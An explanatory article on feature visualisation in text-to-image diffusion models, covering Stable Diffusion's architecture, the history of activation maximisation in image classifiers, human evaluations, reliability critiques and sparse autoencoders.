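# Feature visualisation in text-to-image diffusion models

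## How a text-to-image diffusion model works and what its units are

Feature visualisation is a method for studying the inside of a neural network. A researcher picks one internal quantity, adjusts an input little by little until that quantity becomes large, and then examines the resulting image for clues about what drives it. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which take in a picture and output a label. Text-to-image diffusion models take in a written prompt and output a picture, but researchers can still ask what a unit in the network responds to and whether an optimised input can show it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, May 2026) proposes a way to find out, called latent visualization by optimization (LVO), and applies it to one widely used model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

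### Noising and denoising

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. The standard method comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). It adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to a training image in 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the image remains. The time-step, t, counts these steps. The noise added at each step has a variance β_t, fixed in advance, which Ho and colleagues increase linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02.

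Nobody has to add the increments one at a time, because many small Gaussian disturbances add up to one large Gaussian disturbance. A single formula leads from the clean data to any time-step:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here z is the clean data and z_t is the noisy version at time-step t. The noise ε is an array of the same shape as z whose entries are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The cumulative coefficient ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is the product (1 − β_1)(1 − β_2)…(1 − β_t), which starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0 as t rises.

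With the β values of Ho and colleagues, the weight on the clean image, √ᾱ_t, is about 0.95 at t = 100, 0.28 at t = 500 and 0.006 at t = 1,000. The weight on the noise at those time-steps is about 0.32, 0.96 and almost exactly 1, so the mixture is already mostly noise halfway through the time-steps. Stable Diffusion uses different β values and numbers its time-steps from 0 to 999, which changes the figures somewhat but not the shape of the curve. The squares of the two weights add up to 1 at every time-step, so if the clean data have a variance of 1, the noisy data do too.

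Training repeatedly picks an image, a time-step t and an array of noise ε at random, mixes the image and noise by the formula to get z_t, and feeds z_t and t to the network. The network ε_θ, with weights θ, outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖², the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. The network uses the same weights at every time-step.

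An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean data, since the formula can be solved for z:

ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

Ho and colleagues tracked this estimate during generation and saw the image's large-scale features appear first and the details last.

A procedure called the sampler generates a picture by starting from pure noise at the highest time-step and working down. In its original form, the sampler visits every time-step, so one picture takes 1,000 runs of a large network. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, report that an earlier family of diffusion models needs 25 to 1,000 sequential runs, and count this among the main reasons why such models take so much computation to use.

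Samplers can skip time-steps. A sampler computes ẑ from z_t, then applies the noising formula again with the network's estimate in place of ε, and this calculation works for time-steps much lower than t − 1. Longer jumps rely more on the network's approximate estimate, so users trade quality against time, and 50 steps is a common compromise. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), a study of Stable Diffusion that supplied several parts of LVO, used 50 steps for the images that provided its training data and 100 for its validation data. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) also uses 50 steps, with a different sampler and the larger model SDXL.

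Lei and Yao distinguish a time-step, the number that the network receives as input, from a step, which is one update by the sampler. Fifty steps spread evenly over 1,000 time-steps use only every twentieth time-step. The time-steps that Szokalski and Modrzejewski single out for units in the main layer of their study (1, 61, 301, 421 and several more) are all one above a multiple of 20, which is the pattern a 50-step sampler would produce.

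### The latent, the prompt and the seed

The model of Ho and colleagues worked directly on pixels. Rombach and colleagues argued that this is wasteful, because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people hardly perceive. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image into a smaller array and the decoder turns that array back into an image that looks nearly the same. They then train the diffusion model on these compressed arrays, called latents. From here on, z in the noising formula stands for a latent rather than an image.

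Stable Diffusion follows this design. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and produces four channels. An image of 512 × 512 pixels in three colours (786,432 numbers) becomes a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 (16,384 numbers), which is 48 times smaller. The latent keeps the image's layout, so its top left corner still describes the top left corner of the image.

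The denoising network processes latents, not pixels, and the decoder runs only after the last step. Feature visualisation that optimises an input to this network therefore produces a latent, which must be decoded before anyone can view it. The decoder was trained on latents of real images and may render unusual ones badly.

A fixed, pretrained text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors with 768 numbers each. These vectors are the text condition, c, and the full noise estimate is ε_θ(z_t, t, c). During the last phase of training for version 1.5, which lasted 595,000 steps according to Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 5* page, the developers left out the text in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to denoise without a prompt. At each step, samplers run the network once with the prompt and once without it, then amplify the difference between the two estimates to make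 the image match the prompt more closely. Every quantity inside the network therefore has two values per step, and Cywiński and Deja record only the one from the run with the prompt.

Finally, the seed is the number that fixes the random draws of a run, most importantly the noise from which generation starts. If the model, prompt and sampler settings stay the same, reusing a seed reproduces the same picture, and changing the seed produces a different one. Telling whether a pattern comes from the network or from one particular draw of noise therefore requires comparing several seeds.

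### Inside the U-Net

Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, named for its shape in diagrams. *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a down stage that reduces the resolution of the internal arrays, a middle stage, and an up stage that increases it again. Skip connections carry arrays from the down stage directly to the up stage at the same resolution, so fine spatial detail need not pass through the low-resolution middle stage.

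At every resolution the network holds a stack of channels. A channel, also known as a feature map, is a grid of numbers, one for each position in the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the blocks have these sizes for a 512-pixel image:

| Block | Grid | Channels | Receives the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| down_blocks.0 | 64 × 64 | 320 | yes |
| down_blocks.1 | 32 × 32 | 640 | yes |
| down_blocks.2 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | yes |
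| down_blocks.3 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | no |
| mid_block | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | yes |
| up_blocks.0 | 8 × 8 | 1,280 | no |
| up_blocks.1 | 16 × 16 | 1,280 | yes |
| up_blocks.2 | 32 × 32 | 640 | yes |
| up_blocks.3 | 64 × 64 | 320 | yes |

A block contains two kinds of module. A convolution module computes each new value from a small neighbourhood of positions, using the same weights at every position. An attention module lets distant positions influence one another. Each module computes an increment and adds it to its input, so information it doesn't change passes through.

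The time-step t affects the network through its convolution blocks. The network first turns t into a vector of sines and cosines of different frequencies. Learned layers convert this vector into one number per channel, and the block adds that number to the channel at every position, as the copy of the Stable Diffusion code on GitVerse shows. Changing t therefore raises or lowers whole channels before the next convolution, so the same latent can produce quite different activity at t = 100 and t = 900.

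The prompt enters in the attention blocks. Each contains a self-attention layer, which relates positions of the picture to each other, and then a cross-attention layer, which relates positions to words. Rombach and colleagues write the latter as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the picture, with one vector per position. The keys K and values V come from the text condition, with one key and one value for each word or piece of a word, and d is the number of entries in a query. At each position, the layer scores the query against every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A position whose query strongly matches the key for "rose" receives mostly the value for "rose".

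LVO's main experiments concern a single layer, up_blocks.1.attentions.1, which is the second attention block in the second block of the up stage because numbering starts at zero. Hugging Face's configuration file for version 1.2, from which the developers trained version 1.5, lists a latent 64 positions wide and four resolutions with 320, 640, 1,280 and 1,280 channels. A snapshot of the 1.5 configuration on Hugging Face's *sd v1 5 unet* page lists the same channel counts and a total of 859,520,964 trainable parameters. At this layer's resolution, the latent's width has been halved twice, so the layer has 1,280 channels on a 16 × 16 grid. Cywiński and Deja report the same shape for the activations they collected there. Layer names do not correspond across models. SDXL has three resolutions instead of four, and a block with the same name sits elsewhere in the network.

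There is some reason to expect interpretable content in the layer that LVO examines, which is in the first half of the up stage. Meng and colleagues displayed activations from several diffusion models as images and found noise throughout the down stage, hardly any in the first half of the up stage, and noise again towards the output. However, they were looking for features to use in other vision tasks, and a clean activation map may not show anything a person can name.

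### Units and what they depend on

One run of the network produces 16 × 16 × 1,280 = 327,680 numbers at this layer. Each is an activation, the value of one channel at one position. Each position corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel patch of the finished image, but its activations also reflect other parts of the image because earlier convolution and attention blocks mix information between positions.

A unit is any quantity inside the network whose response researchers study. The simplest choice is a raw channel, one of the 1,280 feature maps. Each channel consists of 256 activations, so researchers who want to rank images by how strongly they excite it must first reduce these to one number, such as their average or maximum. The alternative is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.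 Studies also differ in where they take the activations. Cywiński and Deja apply their sparse autoencoder to a block's output, whereas Lei and Yao first subtract the block's input from its output to isolate what the block contributed. The same channel number can therefore refer to rather different quantities in the two cases.

Researchers use dictionaries because raw channels are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one channel might fire for both cat fur and brickwork. A monosemantic unit responds to one recognisable thing. The boundary depends partly on the observer's vocabulary. A channel that fires for dogs, cats and bears could be called polysemantic because it responds to three kinds of animal, or monosemantic because it responds to furry animals. There is no agreed test, and researchers usually decide by eye.

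A unit's response in a classifier depends only on the image, a(x), but in the U-Net it depends on the noisy latent, the time-step and the prompt, a(z_t, t, c). A search for the input that most activates a unit therefore has to fix t and c while it changes the latent, and the result holds only for those values. Szokalski and Modrzejewski argue that a feature can be active at different time-steps for different reasons, and note that covering every time-step would take 1,000 images per feature. Lei and Yao offer some indirect support from SDXL, where activity related to a given concept moves from the earliest of the blocks they studied towards later ones as denoising proceeds. That finding concerns where in the network a concept is active, so a single unit could still keep one meaning throughout.

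The time-step also affects the network in two ways, by shifting the channels in the convolution blocks and, during training, by setting the proportion of noise in the latent. Feeding the network a clean latent with t = 600 breaks the link between the two and creates an input unlike any from training. The prompt raises a similar problem. During ordinary generation, the latent at t = 600 comes from earlier steps that ran with the same prompt, so latent and prompt agree. An optimiser can pair a latent full of roses with a prompt about towers, and a strong response to that pair may be poor evidence of what the unit does when the model is making a picture.

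## Optimised images for image classifiers, 2009 to 2024

### Activation maximisation

Feature visualisation is simpler in an image classifier than in a diffusion model, since there is no time-step or prompt to fix. Training a classifier means showing it fixed images and changing its weights. Activation maximisation, the standard form of feature visualisation, works the other way round: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The researcher looks for an image x* that solves

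x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

a(x) is the unit's activation on the image x. The regulariser R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets the penalty's weight. With λ = 0, the formula reduces to the plain version given at the start of *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field.

The search usually starts from random noise. A program runs the image through the network, computes the objective, and then uses backpropagation (the same calculation that trains networks) to work out the gradient. The gradient has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the objective would rise if that value rose slightly. The program moves the whole image a small distance along the gradient,

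x ← x + η · ∇[a(x) − λR(x)]

where η is the step size, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. A quite different image might excite the unit more.

The method goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009). Researchers could already search a dataset for the images that activate a unit most strongly, but Erhan and colleagues pointed out that researchers then have to decide how many images to keep, what those images have in common, and which part of each one mattered. When optimising an image, Erhan and colleagues held its norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of squared pixel values, at a constant ρ instead of using a penalty term.

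Some limit on the size of the input is necessary. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum w·x + b, and doubling every value in x doubles w·x, so without a limit the activation can grow without bound. With the norm fixed at ρ, the best input is ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the unit's weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so the program has to search for the input by gradient ascent.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs. The digit networks had been trained without labels, so they were not yet classifiers. The researchers ran the ascent from nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. They also fed each unit's optimised pattern to the other units in the layer and found that it mostly excited its own unit. These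 results suggested that one image could fairly summarise one unit, but larger networks turned out to be more complicated.

The choice of a(x) matters too. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sets out the main options for GoogLeNet, a classifier also known as Inception V1 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A researcher can maximise one channel at one position (a "neuron") or the whole channel. The channel objective rewards a pattern wherever it occurs, so optimisation tends to fill the picture with copies.

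To visualise an output class, Olah and colleagues recommend maximising its score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. This is because the probability of "dog" also rises when the scores for other classes fall, which may be easier to achieve than producing an image of a dog.

Optimisation can also target an entire layer. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from a photograph and amplified whatever a chosen layer had already detected in it. This became known as DeepDream, and the title of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's paper presumably alludes to it. The objective is the sum of the layer's squared activations. Since the gradient of a² is 2a∇a, each unit's effect on the image is weighted by its current activation, and the most active units dominate. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird comes to look more like one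 at every step. The network in the post had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so animals appeared in the sky.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also optimised images for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. A dataset search would also have found arms, but would not have shown whether the network relied on them. The main argument for optimising images is that they can help show what the network relies on. In a photograph of a lawn mower, the grass may have nothing to do with the unit's response, but if grass appears in an image that began as noise, there is more reason to think that it contributes.

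### Why the plain method produces noise

Without a regulariser, the optimised images usually fill with fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a person. They rarely show anything as clear as a dumbbell.

Part of the explanation is that the optimiser can set about 150,000 values in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes classifiers as essentially unspecified outside the natural images they learned from. On other images, many tiny pixel changes, each harmless, can add up to a large activation. Olah and colleagues see a close connection to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

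The gradient itself adds a regular pattern. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces this pattern to strided convolutions. A convolution with stride 2 moves its window two pixels at a time. If the window is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3 of a row, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 fall within two windows while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall within one. During backpropagation, each pixel's gradient is the sum of contributions from every window that contains it, so every other pixel receives twice as many contributions. In two dimensions the imbalance multiplies, and some pixels receive four times as many as others. The gradient then looks like a checkerboard, and several strided layers in a row produce checkerboards at several scales.

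Each step of gradient ascent adds some of this pattern to the picture, regardless of what the unit detects. Odena and colleagues believe that max pooling causes a second, less regular kind of noise. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, so during backpropagation the window's entire gradient goes to one position.

Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the noise. They note that very long optimisation runs begin to show some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates the image.

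### Regularisers

Most work on feature visualisation since 2009 has tried to suppress noise in the optimised images. The methods rely on patterns typical of pixels in photographs, so they may not work as well on the latents of a diffusion model.

Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi brought it to the field in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). For one colour channel, with rows i and columns j, the penalty is

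R(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^{β/2}

With β = 1, a brightness change of h along a row adds h to the penalty, whether it happens at once or gradually. Every rise and fall in noise adds to the total, so the penalty favours flat patches with few boundaries. With β = 2, a sudden change adds h², but spreading it evenly over n pixels adds only n(h/n)² = h²/n, which favours smooth transitions. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β above 1, accepting some loss of sharpness to remove artefacts.

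Blurring the picture slightly after each step has a similar effect. Yosinski and colleagues used it as one of several regularisers in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). A blur weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones, so fine detail survives only if the gradient keeps rebuilding it. Both total variation and blurring also remove legitimate fine detail such as edges. One solution is a decaying blur, which starts strong so that only large shapes can form, then weakens during the run to let detail in.

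Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) observed in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that heavy smoothing tended to produce one blurry object in the centre, whereas ordinary gradient ascent often scattered fragments over the picture, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. They therefore began with heavy smoothing and then sharpened the image, updating the central pixels more than those at the edges. This reduced duplicate fragments but could not guarantee a single object.

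Another approach is to apply random transformations before each step, shifting, rotating or rescaling the picture slightly. A noise pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel loses its effect when the picture moves by one pixel, but a dog's head still looks like a dog's head. Shifting, or jitter, also directly reduces the checkerboard, because the favoured pixels change from step to step and some of the excess cancels out. Olah and colleagues combined shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, followed by a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

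Olah and colleagues also changed how the optimiser adjusts the image. Any image is a sum of waves, with coarse shapes in the low frequencies and fine detail in the high ones. In photographs, the typical strength s of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Olah and colleagues wrote the strength of each wave as s·u and optimised u. The factor s scales both the gradient with respect to u and the effect of any change in u on the image. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave of ten times the frequency therefore changes a hundred times more slowly. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that evens out step sizes between parameters, which cancels much of the scaling of the gradient. They also removed the typical correlations between colours and ran each visualisation for 2,560 steps.

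This rescaling changes which local maximum the ascent reaches first. It adds no penalty, so the best image stays the same, and high frequencies can still build up if the gradient consistently increases them. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method only sped up the search or also acted as a regulariser.

The starting image also influences which maximum the search reaches. A run that begins from a photograph may keep its natural colours and large shapes, so the final picture reflects the starting image as well as the network. This drawback was already clear in DeepDream, where horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves turned into birds and insects. Only comparing runs from different starting images can begin to separate the two influences.

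The most powerful regulariser is a second network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a generator G that turns a list of numbers y, the code, into an image. They then searched for the code instead of the pixels:

y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The gradient passes back from the unit through the classifier to the image, and from there through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed, so the search can only reach images that G can produce. Nguyen and colleagues used λ = 0.005 and also kept each entry of the code within a range typical of real images. The results looked far more realistic than earlier visualisations.

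Realism makes the results harder to interpret, though. Olah and colleagues warn that with a learned generator it may be unclear what comes from the network under study and what from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues maintain that the overall structure in their images does not come from the generator. But their generator had learned to reconstruct images from the activations of one particular classifier, CaffeNet, and image quality fell when they used it to visualise classifiers with other architectures. They also chose their settings by looking for the best pictures, but found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated a neuron.

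Later methods use a text-to-image diffusion model as the generator. DiG-IN adjusts the model's inputs until the finished picture strongly activates a chosen part of a classifier, while DiffExplainer and DEXTER search for text prompts that have this effect. All three use the diffusion model to produce realistic pictures that help explain the classifier. LVO studies the diffusion model itself, so results from the other three methods provide little evidence about whether LVO works.

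### Units with several facets

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several kinds of image. Their main example is the "grocery store" output unit in a version of CaffeNet, which has to respond to rows of fruit and vegetables, a cashier at a till and a shop front seen from the car park. For such a unit, gradient ascent from a single start usually produces one kind of image or a confused mixture. If nothing steers the optimisation towards one kind, different regions of the picture may develop fragments of different kinds.

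They solved this by deriving the starting images from data. For each class, they recorded the 4,096 activations that each of its roughly 1,300 training images produced in a late layer. They reduced these activations to two dimensions, so that similar images lay close together, and grouped the images into ten clusters. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster to make a starting image, which gave ten visualisations per unit. For hidden units, which have no class, they used the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated the unit most.

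The ten "bell pepper" images showed red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups, on the plant or on a cutting board. The network classified two of the "grocery store" images most confidently as "custard apple" and "fig", although they had been optimised to raise the score for "grocery store". Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the facets are real, since many training photographs of grocery stores show little but rows of fruit. They found facets in every layer, and more in the higher layers.

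This is hard to reconcile with the results of Erhan and colleagues, whose nine starting points mostly led to the same pattern. The networks differed greatly in size and task, and the starting points were also very different. Random noise contains no information about peppers, whereas an average of 15 photographs of green peppers already contains their colour and rough layout. A green pepper in the result shows that the unit responds to green peppers, but it is weaker evidence that the unit has a separate "green pepper" mode, because the clustering would divide almost any set of images into ten groups.

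Olah and colleagues judged that this approach had limited success and instead proposed optimising several images at once, with a diversity term that rewards differences between them. To measure similarity, they compute a table G for each image, whose entry G_{ij} is the product of channels i and j summed over all positions. The table shows which channels tend to be active together, regardless of position. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the tables, summed over all pairs of images, so it rises as the images become less alike.

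One unit from Olah and colleagues shows how the diversity term can correct a mistaken interpretation. A single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a surface similar to dog fur. But the diversity term can also introduce features unrelated to the unit, such as the stray eyes Olah and colleagues mention, because it rewards any difference between images.

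Another unit in GoogLeNet responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. This is polysemanticity, a response to unrelated concepts rather than to facets of one concept. Optimising from several starting points or adding a diversity term can bring out all three, but an observer still has to sort the images into concepts. Olah and colleagues took units like this as a hint that individual neurons may be the wrong thing to visualise, and also tried combinations of neurons.

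### Tests with people

For a decade, the case for optimised images rested mostly on how convincing they looked. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the images help people predict what a unit does.

Participants saw reference images for a channel of Inception V1 and then two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it very weakly. They had to pick the strongly activating photograph, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The references were either optimised images, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or natural photographs from ImageNet with extreme activations. The main set-up used nine reference images with very high activation and nine with very low activation. Ten people took part in the first experiment and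 23 in the second.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then tested the claim that optimised images separate causes from coincidences. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 pixel square. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes rather than whole dogs should do well at this. Each of the 323 participants, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, saw only one kind of reference image.

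| Test | Optimised images | Natural images | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Same, second experiment | 72% | 91% | not part of the comparison |
| Second experiment, one strong reference | 64% | 73% | not part of the comparison |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

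Optimised images do carry information, since people who saw them in the first test did much better than chance. They did better still with ordinary photographs, and when they answered correctly they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and it mattered little whether the channels were random or hand-picked for their clear visualisations. Accuracy with optimised images fell from 82% to 72% between two experiments with the same presentation, which suggests that the exact figure depends a good deal on the participants and the channels. Photographs had the advantage in both experiments.

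The test may have favoured photographs, since participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because people want to explain how networks respond to natural images. That seems fair for a classifier, but optimised images might still reveal something else, such as a response that no photograph in the dataset isolates. The photographs that participants judged also came from the extremes of each channel's range, which made the task as easy as possible. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that performance might differ with less extreme images.

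The second test counts more against the method because it targets the supposed advantage of optimisation. Optimised images improved accuracy by about seven percentage points over no references, and photographs did just as well. Two simple rules that required no knowledge of the unit came close, with about 63% accuracy. One was to choose the copy in which the main object was least covered, and the other was to choose the copy in which the square hid the less varied region. Even the two first authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

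Results varied widely between units, however, and a square of fixed size may cover several features at once. The task may therefore have been too coarse to show a real advantage, but the burden of proof is now on those who claim there is one.

### Tests of reliability

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks to show that a unit's visualisation can have nothing to do with how the unit normally behaves.

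Their first construction, a "fooling circuit", starts from two output units of Inception V1: F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E that looks at the input and outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an optimised one. A new unit A combines the three. With k a very large constant and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the circuit amounts to

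A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

On a photograph, E = 1, so the first term is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. During activation maximisation, E = 0, so the second term is zero and the optimiser produces an image of a doughnut. The same method can shuffle the visualisations of a whole layer or replace them with any picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*. When Geirhos and colleagues manipulated every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

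The circuit works because E can easily distinguish natural images from those produced during optimisation. It did so with 99.49% accuracy, since optimisation from random noise never passes through anything like a photograph. A run that began from a realistic picture would at least start with an image that E classifies as natural, though later images in the run might not be classified that way.

The second construction by Geirhos and colleagues needs no classifier. They added units with a threshold so high that no natural image reached it, so the network's ordinary behaviour did not change. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. During optimisation the activations passed the threshold, and the added units dominated the gradient. All 512 units in one layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, then produced nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy.

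Geirhos and colleagues present such circuits as a proof of concept, and nobody expects an ordinary network to contain them. Their practical concern is that a company could pass a regulator's audit with a model whose visualisations it had manipulated in advance.

They also tested an unmodified Inception V1. If an optimised "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, they argue, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. They compared the activations layer by layer using a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, an optimised cat image was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an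 aeroplane or a pizza would be.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones, which may be slightly too strong. An image that repeats one isolated feature across the frame lacks the backgrounds and lighting that photographs share, and every such difference affects a correlation over all the activations in a layer. These differences could cause some of the gap even if the image showed the right feature. But a score near 0 in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units for textures and parts of objects, is much harder to explain this way.

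The last part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose that activations lie between 0 and 1 and that a unit's visualisation is perfect: it gives the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and both values. Someone predicting the unit's activation a(x) for a new image x can always guess the midpoint of these values and never be wrong by more than half the range between them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit and any prediction rule, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualisation on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input.

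The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it does not show that the units in trained networks are usually this misleading. The 82% in the first human test suggests that many are not. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has only the two extremes, but Olah and colleagues checked their readings against dataset examples and wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues still regard feature visualisation as a useful tool.

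The two sides therefore disagree less than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests, but they still dispute how much an optimised image can prove. Geirhos and colleagues would use such images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always with other evidence such as dataset examples, which they note can also be manipulated. They also ask anyone proposing a new visualisation method to run their layer-by-layer comparison on it.

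## Example images, sparse autoencoders and steering in diffusion models, 2024 to 2025

Researchers were already using dataset examples to name units in diffusion models before anyone optimised inputs for those units. Geirhos and colleagues wanted such examples alongside any optimised image. To find them, a researcher generates many pictures, records how strongly a unit responds during each run, and looks for something the pictures with the strongest responses share. The other common method was steering, in which the researcher forces a unit to be active while the model generates a picture and then checks how the picture changes.

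Both methods work better with units that respond to one thing, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained them on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that generates a picture in only one to four steps. Cywiński and Deja did the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski later used one of their dictionaries for LVO.

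### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer with 1,280 channels may have to represent far more than 1,280 things. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent each thing as a direction in the space of channels rather than as a single channel. Only 1,280 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can be nearly so. Surkov and colleagues cite a theorem that an m-dimensional space contains at least exp(mε²/8) vectors of length 1 whose pairwise dot products do not exceed ε. With m = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million vectors. The directions still overlap slightly and interfere when many are active at once, so superposition works only if each input activates few of them. Superposition would also explain polysemantic channels, since many directions have a component along any one channel.

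A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from recorded activations. Let h be the list of m activations at one position of the feature map. The encoder computes

f = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

where b is a learned offset and W_enc is a learned matrix with n rows, one for each SAE feature. Each row produces one number, and TopK keeps the k largest of these n numbers and sets the rest to zero. The entry f_i is the activation of feature i. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations:

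ĥ = W_dec f + b = b + Σ f_i · d_i

The directions d_i are the columns of W_dec, each kept at length 1 during training. At most k terms of the sum are nonzero. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the layer has channels.

Here is a tiny example with invented numbers. The layer has three channels, the dictionary has four features, k is 2 and b is zero. The directions are

d_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d_2 = (0, 0, 1), d_3 = (0.8, −0.6, 0), d_4 = (0, −0.6, 0.8)

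and each encoder row equals the matching direction. For the activations h = (3.8, 3.4, 2), the four rows produce 5, 2, 1 and −0.44. TopK keeps the first two, so f = (5, 2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns 5d_1 + 2d_2 = (3, 4, 2). The error is (0.8, −0.6, 0), with a squared length of 1, compared with 30 for h itself. If d_1 stood for petals and d_3 for brickwork, the first channel would rise in response to either, while features 1 and 3 would keep them apart.

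Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. TopK already limits the number of active features, so the loss doesn't need the penalty on their number or size that some sparse autoencoders use. The second term trains dead features, which never make the top k. They contribute nothing to ĥ, so the first term can't train them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced the remedy that both diffusion studies adopted. It takes the error e = h − ĥ, reconstructs it as ê using only the strongest of the dead features, and sets L_aux = ‖e − ê‖². If feature 3 in the example were dead, this term would train it on the missing (0.8, −0.6, 0), which equals d_3. Both studies set α to 1/32 and counted a feature as dead after it had been inactive for 10 million training samples.

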